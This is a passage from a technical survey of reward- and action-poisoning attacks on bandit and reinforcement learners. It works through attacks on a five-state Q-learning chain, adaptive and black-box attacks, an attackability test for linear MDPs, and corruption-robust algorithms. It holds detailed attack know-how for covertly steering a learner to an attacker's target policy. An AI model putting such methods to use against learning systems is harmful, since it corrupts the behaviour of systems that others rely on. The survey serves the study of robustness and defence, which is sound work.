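He et al. show that no learner with near-optimal clean regret can do better. If an algorithm's expected regret over T rounds is at most R on every uncorrupted problem of this kind, then corruption C of order at least R/d makes its expected regret Ω(T) in the worst case. This extends a result for two features in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020). The bound is for the worst case, and some linear problems resist attack because of the geometry of their features.

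Liu and colleagues settled the minimax regret, which is the best guarantee that any learner can have on the hardest problem, when the set of arms is fixed and the learner knows the corruption level. Up to logarithmic factors, it is

d√T + min(dC, √d × C∞),

where C counts the changes that the learner sees and C∞ adds up the largest planned change in each round. With 100 features, one unit of corruption can thus cost the learner about 100 if the attacker acts after the pull, but only about 10 if they act before it.

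The smaller factor again requires randomness. Liu and colleagues' learner draws each arm at random from a distribution chosen to estimate all the remaining arms about equally well. A deterministic learner has regret of at least order d√T + d × C∞, because an attacker can predict which arms it will pull and alter only the rewards it will observe.

If the learner's regret is measured by the altered rewards, the corruption term can again be of order √C. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) examines the factor that multiplies √C. In previous bounds this factor was of order √(1/Δ), ignoring logarithms and the number of features, where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best. On clean data, however, the regret can be much smaller than 1/Δ suggests, because pulling a third arm may reveal, with little regret, which of two nearly equal arms is better. The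 regret then depends on c*, the least regret a learner must incur to gather enough information to identify the best arm. A corruption term of order √(c*C) was therefore a natural goal.

Zhao and Tan proved that this is impossible in general. They constructed problems in which c* stays bounded while Δ is as small as one likes, and showed that for large enough C and T every learner has regret of order at least

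min(√T, √(C/Δ)).

The bound has this form because cancelling a gap of Δ uses only Δ of the budget per round, so a budget of C lasts for C/Δ rounds. Over those rounds, a learner that cannot tell the best arm from the others may have regret of order √(C/Δ). With C = 100 and Δ = 0.0001, the bound is about 1,000 for long runs, ignoring constants, whereas √(c*C) would be about 10 for c* = 1.

Their algorithm nearly matches this limit in its dependence on the gap, with a factor of Δ^(−129/256) where the lower bound has Δ^(−128/256). When there are infinitely many arms, even a √C term may be unachievable. Zhao and Tan give one fixed problem on which every learner's regret is at least of order C^(2/3) when C is about √T.

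## A tabular reinforcement learner on a five-state chain

In an MDP, an action also affects where the learner goes next, so an attacker who alters rewards can influence which data the learner collects. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies this on a chain of five states with a wall at the left end and a goal at the right. The agent can move left or right, but moving left from the leftmost state leaves it where it is. Every move gives a reward of −0.1. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent starts again.

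The best policy is always to move right. The attacker wants the agent to move right in every state except the leftmost, where it should keep walking into the wall. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%, the true Q-values are as follows.

| State | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (at the wall) | 0.247 | 0.385 |
| 2 | 0.247 | 0.539 |
| 3 | 0.385 | 0.710 |
| 4 (next to the goal) | 0.539 | 0.900 |

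### How an altered reward spreads

The agent doesn't know these values. It estimates them by Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry for each state and action. After every move, it updates the entry for that move:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward seen + 0.9 × largest Q in the next state).

In the experiments α is 0.9, so each update almost replaces the old entry. Like the ε-greedy bandit algorithm, the agent explores by picking a move at random in 10% of steps.

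Suppose the agent has learned the correct table and then happens to hit the wall. The true reward is −0.1, but the attacker adds 0.2, so the agent sees 0.1. The new entry for moving left is

0.1 × 0.247 + 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.385) = 0.427,

which is more than the 0.385 for moving right. A single altered reward has changed the policy. The agent now hits the wall again, and if the attacker again adds 0.2, the entry rises to 0.478. With further repetitions it approaches 1.

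After those two altered rewards, a left move from state 2 also raises its own entry, from 0.247 to 0.322, although the attacker did not alter that move's reward. Once the entry at the wall is close to 1, moving left from state 2 appears to be worth 0.8, compared with 0.539 for moving right, so the agent walks back to the wall. In a bandit with separate arms, altering one arm's reward would leave the estimates for the others unchanged.

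This spreading can also hinder the attacker. The target policy requires the agent to move right in state 2, so the attacker must either add less at the wall or make left moves from state 2 look worse.

### How large each change must be

Suppose an attacker can change each reward by at most x. Always adding x raises every Q-value by x(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10x, and always subtracting x lowers them by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues proved that, whatever the attacker does within this limit, the agent's Q-values eventually stay within 10x of the true values. The proof assumes that α shrinks over time and that the agent keeps trying every move in every state.

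At the wall, moving right is better by 0.139. The attacker can subtract at most 20x from this gap, so the attack must fail if x is below 0.0069. This gap is the smallest in the table, so the agent then eventually learns the entire correct policy. If only immediate rewards counted, the attack would have to fail for any x below 0.069. The limit is ten times smaller here because small changes accumulate over future steps.

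An attack can succeed if the attacker can change each reward by up to x, where x is greater than 0.132. The attacker plans a new table in which every wanted move is worth x/1.9 more than before and every unwanted move x/1.9 less, then calculates the rewards that would produce it. Each entry shifts by at most x/1.9, and so does the value of the next state, which is weighted by 0.9, so no reward has to change by more than x/1.9 + 0.9x/1.9 = x. At the wall, the left move overtakes the right one once 2x/1.9 exceeds 0.139, which gives the threshold of 0.132.

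A limit of 0.132 is sufficient but not necessary. For a fixed attack, which makes the same change every time the agent makes a given move, the smallest limit that works on this chain is about 0.103. At a limit of x, the attacker can make hitting the wall forever appear to be worth up to 10(x − 0.1), while walking to the goal still appears to be worth at least 0.385 − 3.44x. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks were still effective at a limit of 0.1 in 100,000-step simulations, but a run of that length cannot show that a fixed attack would last.

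### Attackers who watch the learner

Fixed attacks are slow because the target policy leads the agent away from the wall, and the attacker cannot teach the agent to walk into the wall until it gets there. If each episode starts next to the goal and the agent already prefers to move right, it moves left in only 5% of steps and takes about 8,000 steps on average to reach the wall. With one more state in the chain, it would take about 153,000.

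An adaptive attacker also sees the agent's current table and can steer the agent. Zhang and colleagues' Fast Adaptive Attack does this on the chain as follows:

1. It makes left moves look better until the agent walks to the wall.
2. At the wall, it makes hitting the wall look better than moving right.
3. It then teaches the agent to move right in the other states, starting with the one nearest the wall.

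For each move, the attacker calculates the smallest reward change that puts the target move ahead after the next update. The order matters because an agent that has already learned to move right in state 2 would rarely reach the wall.

With a limit of 1 on each change, the agent's table disagreed with the target policy for about 30 steps on average under an adaptive attack, and for 13 under a version that Zhang and colleagues improved with reinforcement learning. Under a fixed attack with a limit of 0.2, it disagreed for about 9,430 steps. These limits differ, but raising the limit helped fixed attacks only slightly. When every attacker had a limit of 2, the number of steps grew exponentially with the length of the chain for the best fixed attack found, and linearly for the adaptive ones. At a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones.

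The theory explains only part of this speed. The proven bound for the adaptive attack contains a factor of (2/0.1)^k, where k is the number of states in which the attacker wants a particular move. The chain has four such states, so the factor is 160,000, far more than the 30 steps observed. The bound is polynomial in the total number of states only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of that total.

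Adaptive attackers also do more damage in bandits, according to *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025). A learner trained to withstand non-adaptive attackers had a regret of about 14 against one of them, but about 45 against an adaptive attacker with the same budget.

### Small changes forever or large changes rarely

An attacker who relies on small additions to the reward has to keep making them after the agent reaches the target policy, however quickly it got there. The true reward for hitting the wall is −0.1 each time, and hitting it forever is worth −1. If the additions stop, the agent will learn this and leave. The attack cost therefore grows in proportion to the time the agent spends at the wall.

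The attacker can instead leave the wanted moves alone and make the others look worse. It must then subtract more than 1.385 from the reward whenever the agent moves right from state 1, so that the move appears to be worth less than −1. Each change is about ten times the 0.132 threshold, but the agent soon stops making that move except when it explores. Bandit attackers keep their total change to the rewards small in the same way, by altering only the arm they want the learner to avoid.

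Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, worked out this strategy for MDPs in which every policy keeps visiting every state. Their attacker knows the true rewards and transitions but not the learner's algorithm. To force a target policy, the attacker must make it better than every other policy by some margin. The paper proves that it is enough to make the target better by that margin than the policies that differ from it in a single state. With 20 states and two actions, this takes 20 comparisons instead of more than a million. Finding the smallest reward changes is then a convex optimisation problem, which always has a solution if rewards can take any value.

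The extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, shows that a learner with low regret can be misled at low attack cost in MDPs, as in bandits. If the learner's regret is of order √T, the number of times it departs from the target policy is also of order √T, as is the total cost of an attack that does not alter target actions.

An attacker may find it easier to change transitions than rewards. In inventory management, for example, supply and demand determine the next state. But changing transitions alone does not always work. On the chain, the worst an attacker can do to a right move from state 1 is to send the agent back to the wall. The move is then worth −0.1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1, the same as hitting the wall. The attacker can produce a tie but cannot make the target policy strictly better without also changing what happens when the agent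 follows it.

An attacker who can alter both rewards and transitions can also lower an action's value by making a valuable next state less likely. This can require a smaller change than altering the action's reward if next states differ widely in value. The extended attack first changes the transitions for which this is true, then changes rewards to make up the remaining difference.

### Attackers who don't know the environment

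An attacker could plausibly know every reward and transition in a small table, but this is hard in large environments, as *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) points out. For example, a seller who posts fake reviews probably doesn't know how the market behaves or which ranking algorithm the platform uses.

Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack called U2 for this situation. It requires several learners that face the same environment one after another. The attacker uses the first learners to explore, replacing all their rewards with random rewards of 0 or 1, each equally likely. All policies are then equally good, but a learner can only find this out by trying every action in every state many times. A learner that neglected an action would also neglect it in an environment where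 that action was slightly better, and so would break its performance guarantee.

The attacker uses these learners' experience to estimate a range of possible environments. The attacker then chooses reward changes that would force the target policy in all of them and applies these changes to the remaining learners. With enough learners and enough steps for each, the average cost per step tends to zero.

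The exploration can take very long, though. For a problem the size of the chain, with 1,000 learners and an attacker who accepts reward changes up to 1 larger than necessary, the rule for ending exploration requires more than 15 million observations of each action in each state. The guarantee also assumes that every policy reaches every state.

### Changing the learner's actions

*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) considers an attacker who sits between the learner and the environment and replaces the learner's actions, for instance by changing the braking force in a self-driving car. The learner sees the reward and next state that result from the replacement but attributes them to the action it chose.

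A simple attack swaps the best action and the target action. The learner ends up choosing the target action, but the environment still receives the best one, so the learner's true reward does not fall. The attacker also has to intervene at almost every step.

Liu and Lai's attacker instead leaves the target action alone and replaces any other choice with the worst action available, so every departure from the target policy looks like a bad decision. This works only if the target action is not the worst one in any state. The target policy on the chain fails this condition because it makes the agent hit the wall in state 1, where no action is worse.

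An attacker who doesn't know the environment must first find out which action is worst. In episodes of H steps, when the learner picks an unwanted action, the attacker usually replaces it with the target action, which provides data about the target policy's value. With probability 1/H, the attacker instead substitutes the action that could be worst according to a confidence bound. Against UCB-H, a form of Q-learning that adds an uncertainty bonus like that of the UCB bandit rule, the number of replaced actions grows only like log T.

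Liu and Lai simulated this attack on three learners in an environment with ten states and five actions, for 10 billion steps. The attack cost grew like log T here too. With these settings, their explicit bound for general learners exceeds the total number of steps, so it is much weaker evidence.

### When rewards have a fixed range

On the chain, the attack that leaves rewards for the target actions unchanged needs rewards below −1.4 elsewhere, while true rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.9. A learner given this range could reject the poisoned rewards. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examines what an attacker can still do if every reward must stay between 0 and 1. It assumes that the attacker intervenes only when the learner departs from the target policy, since otherwise the cost could grow in proportion to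 T.

Their counterexample has two states and two steps per episode. In each state the learner can stay or switch to the other state. The reward for staying is 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and the reward for switching is always 1. The attacker wants the learner to always stay. The table compares the two options in the first state at the first step, assuming the learner stays at the second step.

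| Attack | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Rewards only, between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 or more |
| Actions only | 0.5 | 0.5 or more |
| Rewards and actions | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Rewards only, no limit (−0.2 reported) | 0.5 | 0.4 |

An attacker who can alter only rewards can do no better than report 0 for the switch. But the learner still reaches the second state, where staying earns a reward of 0.6, and the attacker may not alter that reward because staying there is part of the target policy. A good next state can therefore make switching worthwhile even at the lowest possible reward, whereas in a bandit reporting 0 for the better arm is enough because the pull doesn't affect later rewards.

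An attacker who can alter only actions can change the switch to a stay. The learner then receives 0.25 twice, the same as if it had chosen to stay, so the attacker can only make the two choices tie. This agrees with Liu and Lai's condition, because staying is the worst action in the first state.

The attack succeeds when the attacker makes both changes, replacing every unwanted action with the target action and reporting a reward of 0. Replacing the action prevents the learner from reaching a better state, and the zero reward makes the unwanted action look worse than the target action. The attacker does not need to know anything about the environment. In the example, each unwanted action appears to reduce the learner's reward by 0.25, so a learner with regret R chooses unwanted actions at most 4R times. If the regret is of order √T, so is the attack cost, up to logarithmic factors.

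Rangi and colleagues show that an attack that works against every learner of this kind must have at least this order of cost. One learner designed to tolerate corruption has regret of order √T + C², which grows more slowly than T if C is below order √T. The log T cost of attacking UCB-H is consistent with their result, because UCB-H's regret can grow like log T when there are clear gaps between actions.

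The impossibility result applies only to attackers who don't alter the rewards for the target actions. If the attacker could also report 0.31 instead of 0.25 for staying in the first state, staying would appear to be worth 0.62, more than the 0.6 for switching. The attacker would then have to alter both rewards in every episode that starts there. Whether an attack can succeed with little corruption therefore depends on the environment and the target policy. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) tests this for linear MDPs with a convex program.

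When rewards are unbounded, the attacker can always succeed by changing rewards alone. In the example, the attacker only has to report a reward below −0.1 for the switch. Rangi and colleagues also give an attack for the case where the attacker doesn't know the environment. It estimates the average rewards but not the transitions, and subtracts enough from the reward to outweigh any advantage the learner could gain in the remaining steps. Each change is therefore larger, roughly in proportion to episode length, but the total change to the rewards still grows like √T. Unlike U2, the attack needs only one learner and no separate exploration phase.

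### Attacks through another agent

An attacker who cannot change the learner's rewards, transitions or actions may still control another agent in the same environment. A hostile driver, for example, could teach a self-driving car bad habits by driving in a certain way. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies an attacker who changes the other agent's policy, and measures the attacker's effort by how far the new policy departs from that agent's normal behaviour.

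Such an attack can be impossible. Suppose a second agent on the chain can only block the first agent's path. A blocked move to the right incurs a penalty of 0.1 and leaves the first agent where it is, just as hitting the wall does, so blocking can never make moving into the wall the better choice.

It is also hard to tell whether such an attack exists. A reward attacker can adjust each action separately, but one change in the other agent's behaviour may affect all of the learner's options in a state, as well as the states the learner reaches later. The paper proves that deciding whether any policy of the other agent forces the target policy is NP-hard, even in a tabular MDP, so no efficient algorithm can answer the question in every case unless P = NP. The paper does give conditions that guarantee an attack exists.

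## Reward poisoning in linear Markov decision processes

In a tabular MDP, an attacker can make one action's reward look worse without changing the rewards the learner sees for other actions. A linear MDP limits the attacker's ability to do this. If φ is the vector of d features of a state and action, the reward is φ · θ, the sum of the features weighted by an unknown vector θ, and the Q-function of any policy is also linear in the features. As in a linear bandit, every reward affects the estimates for other actions, so true rewards for one action can outweigh false rewards for another.

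*When Can You Poison Rewards?* gives a test for whether an attacker can make a learner adopt a target policy π† in a linear Markov decision process. The paper calls a problem attackable if, for any no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow π† in all but a vanishing share of T episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T.

### The attackability program

Suppose the attacker knows the environment and looks for false weights θ† under which π† would be the best policy. The test is an optimisation problem that maximises a margin ε under three constraints:

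- **Margin:** in every state that π† visits, Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action a.
- **Zero cost:** in those states, φ(s, π†(s)) · θ† = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ.
- **Range:** the length of θ† is at most √d.

Here Q† is the Q-function of π† when rewards come from θ†. Each step of an episode has its own weights, and the constraints apply at every step. The paper's theorem states that the problem is attackable if and only if the largest possible margin, ε*, is positive.

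The margin constraint makes every departure from π† look worse by at least ε. The zero-cost constraint leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged, since changing them in nearly every episode would make the attack cost proportional to T. The range constraint holds the false weights to the same limit as the true weights.

With finitely many states and actions, Q† depends linearly on θ†, so the program is convex and standard software can solve it. The test is therefore much easier than deciding whether an attacker can succeed through another agent, which is NP-hard.

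### Two examples with one step

Suppose the true weights are (1, 0) and the target action has features (0.5, 0), so it earns 0.5. The learner has one other action, the rival. The zero-cost constraint requires the first false weight to be 1. With two features, θ† has length at most √2, so the second false weight can be anything from −1 to 1.

| Rival's features | True reward | Lowest apparent reward | ε* |
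|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | 0.7 |

A rival with features (1, 0) has twice the target's reward under any weights, so the attacker cannot lower its reward without lowering the target's. The reward of a rival with features (0.6, 0.8) also depends on the second weight, which doesn't affect the target. The attacker can make this rival look worse than the target by setting that weight to −1. Even if the learner rejects rewards outside 0 to 1, a second weight of −0.75 lowers the rival's apparent reward to 0, which is 0.5 below the target's.

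### Why a positive margin is enough

The attacker leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged and reports φ · θ† as the reward for every other action. The learner then sees the rewards of a linear MDP with weights θ†, in which each departure from π† loses at least ε*. A learner with regret R therefore departs at most R/ε* times, and the attacker changes the reward by a bounded amount each time.

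In the example with a margin of 0.7, suppose the learner's regret is 1,000 after a million rounds. The learner has then chosen the rival at most 1,429 times. The attacker changed the reward from 0.6 to −0.2 each time, for a total change of at most 1,143. Measured by the true rewards, the learner has lost about 100,000.

When the problem has several steps, this proof needs a condition that is missing from the program. The program calculates the value of each departure from π† as if the learner followed π† afterwards. For example, π† might turn left at a junction, but brake if it were on the right-hand road. The program then calculates the value of a right turn as if the learner would brake, but a real learner could drive on and collect any rewards along that road. The attacker therefore has to make driving on look bad as well, and shared features may prevent this.

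### Why a negative margin can protect a learner

For the other direction, the paper only has to find one no-regret learner that resists every attack of sublinear cost. It uses a version of LSVI-UCB, an algorithm that fits the Q-function by least squares, working back from the last step of an episode, and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose an attack of sublinear cost succeeds. The learner then takes target actions in nearly every episode, and nearly all its data about them are honest.
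2. Its estimates for those actions approach the true values.
3. The learner still prefers the target actions, so it must estimate that the rivals are no better.
4. Its estimates then supply weights θ† that meet the constraints with a margin of at least zero, which is impossible if ε* is negative.

In the example with ε* = −0.5, a learner that keeps choosing the target estimates the first weight to be close to 1 and so predicts a reward of 1 for the rival. To prevent this, the attacker would have to make the target's own reward appear to be 0 or less. This requires subtracting 0.5 from the reward in nearly every round, or about 500,000 in total over a million rounds.

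This protection depends on the learner using the features. An ordinary UCB bandit algorithm that treats the two actions as separate arms is still a no-regret learner. The attacker could subtract 0.7 from the rival's reward at each pull, and the total change to the rewards would grow only like log T. "Not attackable" therefore means that at least one no-regret learner resists the attack, so a system that uses a different one may still be vulnerable.

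The proof also has a gap where the range constraint matters. Suppose the rival has features (0.9, 0.1). Within the range constraint, its apparent reward cannot fall below 0.8, so ε* = −0.3. But an attacker could report 0.4 for every pull of the rival. The weights (1, −5) fit these rewards perfectly and make the target look better. The paper's learner penalises large weights to rule out such estimates, but the penalty grows only like √T, so on the order of √T pulls are enough to overcome it. A learner that rejected all weight vectors longer than √2 would resist this attack.

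This learner also differs from standard LSVI-UCB in its penalty, which is constant in the standard version. The paper proves a regret bound of order T^(3/4) for its version, compared with the usual √T. For a problem with 20 states, ten features and ten steps per episode, the penalty outweighs the data for about the first 6.4 million episodes.

If ε* is zero, the attacker can at best produce a tie. The paper argues that a tie is not enough, but its argument covers only attackers who use fixed false weights of the kind the program describes. The corresponding theorem in *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023), which studies learners that choose a set of items in each round, excludes this case because the result depends on how the learner breaks ties.

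### Linear bandits

When each episode has one step, the program reduces to a condition that Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) proved for linear bandits in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* Their example has three arms and true weights (1, 1). The last column below shows the rewards under one choice of false weights.

| Arm | Features | True reward | Reward under (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
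| B | (1, 2) | 3 | −1 |
| C | (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 |

If the attacker's target is A, the zero-cost constraint keeps the second weight at 1. Whatever the first weight is, the rewards of B and C add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more and beats A. Lowering B's reward raises C's. Without C, the attacker could use the weights (−2, 1), which reduce B's reward to 0. (Dividing all features and weights by 10 brings them within the paper's limits without changing the result.)

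Wang and Xu's version limits the length of the weights to 1 instead of √d, which can change whether the attack is feasible. In the earlier example with ε* = 0.7, the limit of 1 leaves (1, 0) as the only possible weights, and ε* falls to −0.1. A learner that knows this tighter limit can work out the rival's reward from the target's reward alone.

When every arm has its own feature, as in an ordinary bandit, the attacker can lower the other arms' rewards independently. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary bandits are always attackable, which agrees with the attacks on UCB described earlier that require little total change to the rewards.

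### Robustness against one target

The same three arms show that a negative margin for one target policy may guarantee little. An attacker who cannot make the learner choose A can target C. The false weights (−1, 0) leave C's reward at 1 and make both other arms look worse, so the attack succeeds at sublinear cost. C and A have the same true reward, so the learner loses 2 per round, as much as if the attack on A had worked. A system is safe from this kind of harm only if the test gives a negative margin for every policy that would do serious damage.

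The program can also search over a set of target policies, with several acceptable actions in each state, if all the policies visit the same states. Otherwise, the attacker has to test each policy separately. An attacker who only needs a robot to leave its route, for example, has many more chances of success than one who needs it to follow a particular path.

Even if every harmful policy had a negative margin, an attack could still do temporary damage. The definition counts an attack as successful only if the learner follows π† in nearly all episodes, so one that works half the time does not qualify. For combinatorial bandits, Balasubramanian and colleagues prove a stronger form of robustness, in which some learner chooses the target in at most half the rounds once T is large enough.

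The condition is easy to check. The attacker makes everything outside the target set look as bad as possible, and succeeds if the target then looks best. Suppose the target is a route along three streets with a total average delay of 1.5. If there is also a direct street and no reported delay can exceed 1, the direct street always looks better and the attack fails.

They also require the time before an attack succeeds to grow at most polynomially with the number of items. Without this requirement, an attacker could treat every set of items as a separate arm. Even 20 items form more than a million sets, and an attack cost proportional to that number might be sublinear in T and still exceed T in any realistic run.

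### Tabular problems

A tabular MDP is a linear MDP with one feature for each state-action pair, so the zero-cost constraint fixes only the rewards of target actions in the states that π† visits. The attacker can change every other reward independently. A tabular MDP can therefore be robust only if the size of the rewards is limited.

Rangi and colleagues' two-state counterexample, in which changing rewards alone fails, fits this description. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and episodes can start in either state, the program gives ε* = −0.1, which is 0.5 for staying minus 0.6 for switching.

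The paper also presents the five-state chain's attack threshold of 0.132 as a special case, but this does not follow from the program as stated. The attack behind that threshold also raises the rewards of target actions, and its cost grows in proportion to T. Under the zero-cost constraint, when episodes can start in any state, the attacker needs the cut of more than 1.385 described earlier.

### An attacker who has to learn the environment

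An attacker who does not know the true weights cannot solve the program at the start. For linear bandits, Wang and colleagues proposed an attack in two stages:

1. For the first T₁ rounds, the attacker reports rewards from invented weights under which the target arm is best. The learner pulls that arm most of the time, and the attacker records its true rewards.
2. The attacker solves the program with the estimated reward. If the margin is positive, they lower the other arms' rewards and leave the target's alone.

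A longer first stage gives better estimates but leaves more false data for the attacker to correct. Against LinUCB, the one-step counterpart of LSVI-UCB, the best length for the first stage is T₁ = √T, and the attacker changes the rewards by a total of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. Over a million rounds, the first stage lasts 1,000 rounds and the total change is about 32,000 before constants. Against Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm designed to tolerate corruption, the total rises to order T^(4/5), or about 63,000.

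Between the stages, the attack on LinUCB corrects the false rewards for the target in a single step. If the target's observed rewards averaged 0.9 over 1,000 pulls but its true mean is 0.5, the correction is one reward of about −400. A learner that checks the range of its rewards would reject that reward. Wang and colleagues also note that a learner could detect the change in rewards between the stages.

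*When Can You Poison Rewards?* extends the two-stage attack to linear MDPs and spreads the correction over many episodes, so that every reward stays between 0 and 1. Its cost is of order

d^(3/2) × H^(5/2) × S × T^(3/4),

where H is the number of steps per episode and S the number of states. The theorem assumes that

- the attacker knows the features,
- the learner builds an optimistic model of the environment, as algorithms of the UCRL family do,
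- every episode starts within a known set of states, and no action leads out of it,
- the learner's data cover the relevant features well enough,
- both stages find a margin of order 1/S, the first of them early enough,
- a suitable schedule of corrections exists,
- the learner's regret stays below a stated bound after the rewards change.

The proof for linear MDPs relies heavily on the last assumption, whereas Wang and colleagues proved the corresponding step for LinUCB. The factors in front of T^(3/4) are also large. With ten features, ten steps and 20 states, they multiply to 200,000, and the bound falls below the largest possible attack cost, HT, only after about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ episodes. The theorem shows that an attacker can succeed without knowing the environment if these conditions hold, but it does not show that the attack cost is small in practice.

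If either stage fails to find a margin, the procedure returns "non-attackable", though a different attack might still work. But lack of knowledge can be a real obstacle. Balasubramanian and colleagues constructed a combinatorial bandit that only an attacker who knows the environment can attack successfully.

### Experiments on control tasks

Most control tasks are not linear MDPs in any obvious features. The experiments in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* therefore use CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to produce features in which rewards and transitions are approximately linear. They cover three standard simulated tasks, each with its own target behaviour:

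- Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot that should run forwards and that the attacker wants to run backwards,
- Mountain-Car, a car that should climb one hill and that the attacker wants to climb the opposite one,
- Pendulum, which the learner should balance upright and the attacker wants to hold at 90 degrees.

Training is random, so different runs produced different features for the same task. The program classified some as attackable and others as robust. For each task, the experiment collected 100 representations of each class and attacked a learner for up to 20,000 episodes. It then checked whether growth in the attack cost slowed and whether the learner showed the target behaviour. The table gives the share of representations for which the result matched the program's classification.

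| Task | Attackable: cost slows | Attackable: target behaviour appears | Robust: cost does not slow | Robust: target behaviour does not appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain-Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The results are good evidence that the attack works when the program predicts it will, but weaker evidence of robustness. Every test in the table used the paper's own white-box attack, and a different attack may succeed where that one fails. Even with this attack alone, learners showed the target behaviour in 7% to 12% of the cases that the program classified as robust.

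The cost measure is also easy to pass. It fits a straight line to the attack cost over roughly the first 500 episodes and checks whether the later cost stays below that line. An attacker who changed rewards by 10 per episode during those episodes and by 5 per episode after that would pass, even though the total cost would grow in proportion to T.

### What learned features reveal about a task

Half-Cheetah has the same physics and rewards in every run, yet the program classified some of its representations as attackable and others as robust, so the classification does not depend on the task alone. The paper is inconsistent about whether the result applies to the original environment. Its theoretical section warns that it may not, but its conclusion describes the test as an accurate predictor of attack success there.

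Whether an attack succeeds can depend on the features. Suppose two actions earn rewards of 0.5 and 1. If their features are (0.5, 0) and (1, 0), an attacker cannot make the first look better with sublinear total corruption, as shown above. If each action has its own feature, the attacker can lower the second action's reward. The shared features protect the learner because they build in the rule that the second action always earns twice as much as the first. If training produced this rule by mistake, the learner could choose badly even without an attack.

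The experiments also don't show how common robust tasks are, because the experimenters chose the equal split between the two classes. They stopped training early and tuned its settings by hand to get enough representations of each.

A further test used synthetic linear MDPs with 20 states and five actions to measure how errors in the inputs affect the verdict. When ε* was above 0.1 or below −0.1, random errors in the reward weights left the verdict unchanged at least 98% of the time. When ε* was closer to zero, the largest errors reduced this to 60%. Errors in the transition probabilities never changed the verdict, but even small errors in the features often did. In the control tasks, a neural network has to approximate the features, so the sign of ε* is reliable only if the learned features are accurate.

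## Reinforcement learners designed to tolerate corruption

The learners in the last two sections mostly treated observed rewards as accurate. A learner can instead be designed to tolerate some corruption by giving up some reward, as robust bandit algorithms do. Theorists usually study this in episodic MDPs, where the agent starts again after each of T episodes of H steps. The attacker may falsify the rewards and may also change the agent's next state. Unless stated otherwise, regret here is measured against the best policy in the uncorrupted environment, and the total reward in an episode is at most 1.

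### From C√T to √T + C

Elimination methods for bandits do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because they try all the remaining options equally often. If an episode has 20 steps with two actions each, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward, an agent that picks evenly among the actions finds the reward about once in a million episodes. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) proved that naive elimination can have regret exponential in the episode length H. It combined elimination with optimism, which means following the policy with the highest plausible value, and ran several copies of the learner with different tolerances for corruption. The resulting learner does not need C, the number of corrupted episodes, as an input. Its regret is of order (1 + C)√T + C², ignoring the size of the problem.

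*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reduced this to √T + C², but its algorithm's running time grows with the number of policies. That year, Tianhao Wu and colleagues reached √T + C for a learner that knows C, and proved a matching lower bound. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) then achieved √T + C for a learner that does not know C. If the best policy beats every other by at least Δ and episodes always start in the same state, this bound improves to the smaller of 1/Δ and √T, plus C.

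Their method also runs several copies and, as in the bandit version, runs the more cautious ones less often. The learner scales up each copy's total reward to make the copies comparable. If a copy that allows for little corruption does much worse than a more cautious one, there must be more corruption than the less cautious copy allowed for, so the learner drops that copy.

For linear MDPs, Wei and colleagues found a computationally efficient learner with regret of order √((1 + C)T) and an inefficient one with regret of order √T + C. The table gives the values of the formulas for a million episodes, ignoring constants.

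| Bound | C = 100 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + C)√T + C² | 111,000 | 110 million |
| √T + C² | 11,000 | 100 million |
| √((1 + C)T) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| √T + C | 1,100 | 11,000 |

In the last column, the attacker corrupts 1% of the episodes. The first two bounds then exceed a million, which is the most the learner can lose. In the best bound, C contributes 10,000 and √T contributes 1,000, for an average loss of 0.011 per episode. As with bandits, running more episodes at the same rate of corruption cannot bring this average below 0.01, and no algorithm could avoid a loss of order C.

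The constants weaken the tabular bound further, because they multiply C by the number of states, the number of actions and a power of H. With 20 states and five actions, the corruption term reaches a million at 1% corruption, even before it is multiplied by the power of H.

### Why wider confidence intervals can fail

In a tabular problem, the learner can protect itself by widening its confidence intervals, as in a bandit. This is not enough when features are shared. Wei and colleagues show why with a contextual bandit that has one unknown weight, whose true value is 1. In each round the learner chooses between features a and −a, which earn rewards of a and −a. For the first 100 rounds, a = 1 and the attacker reverses the rewards. After that, a = 0.01 and the attacker leaves the rewards unchanged.

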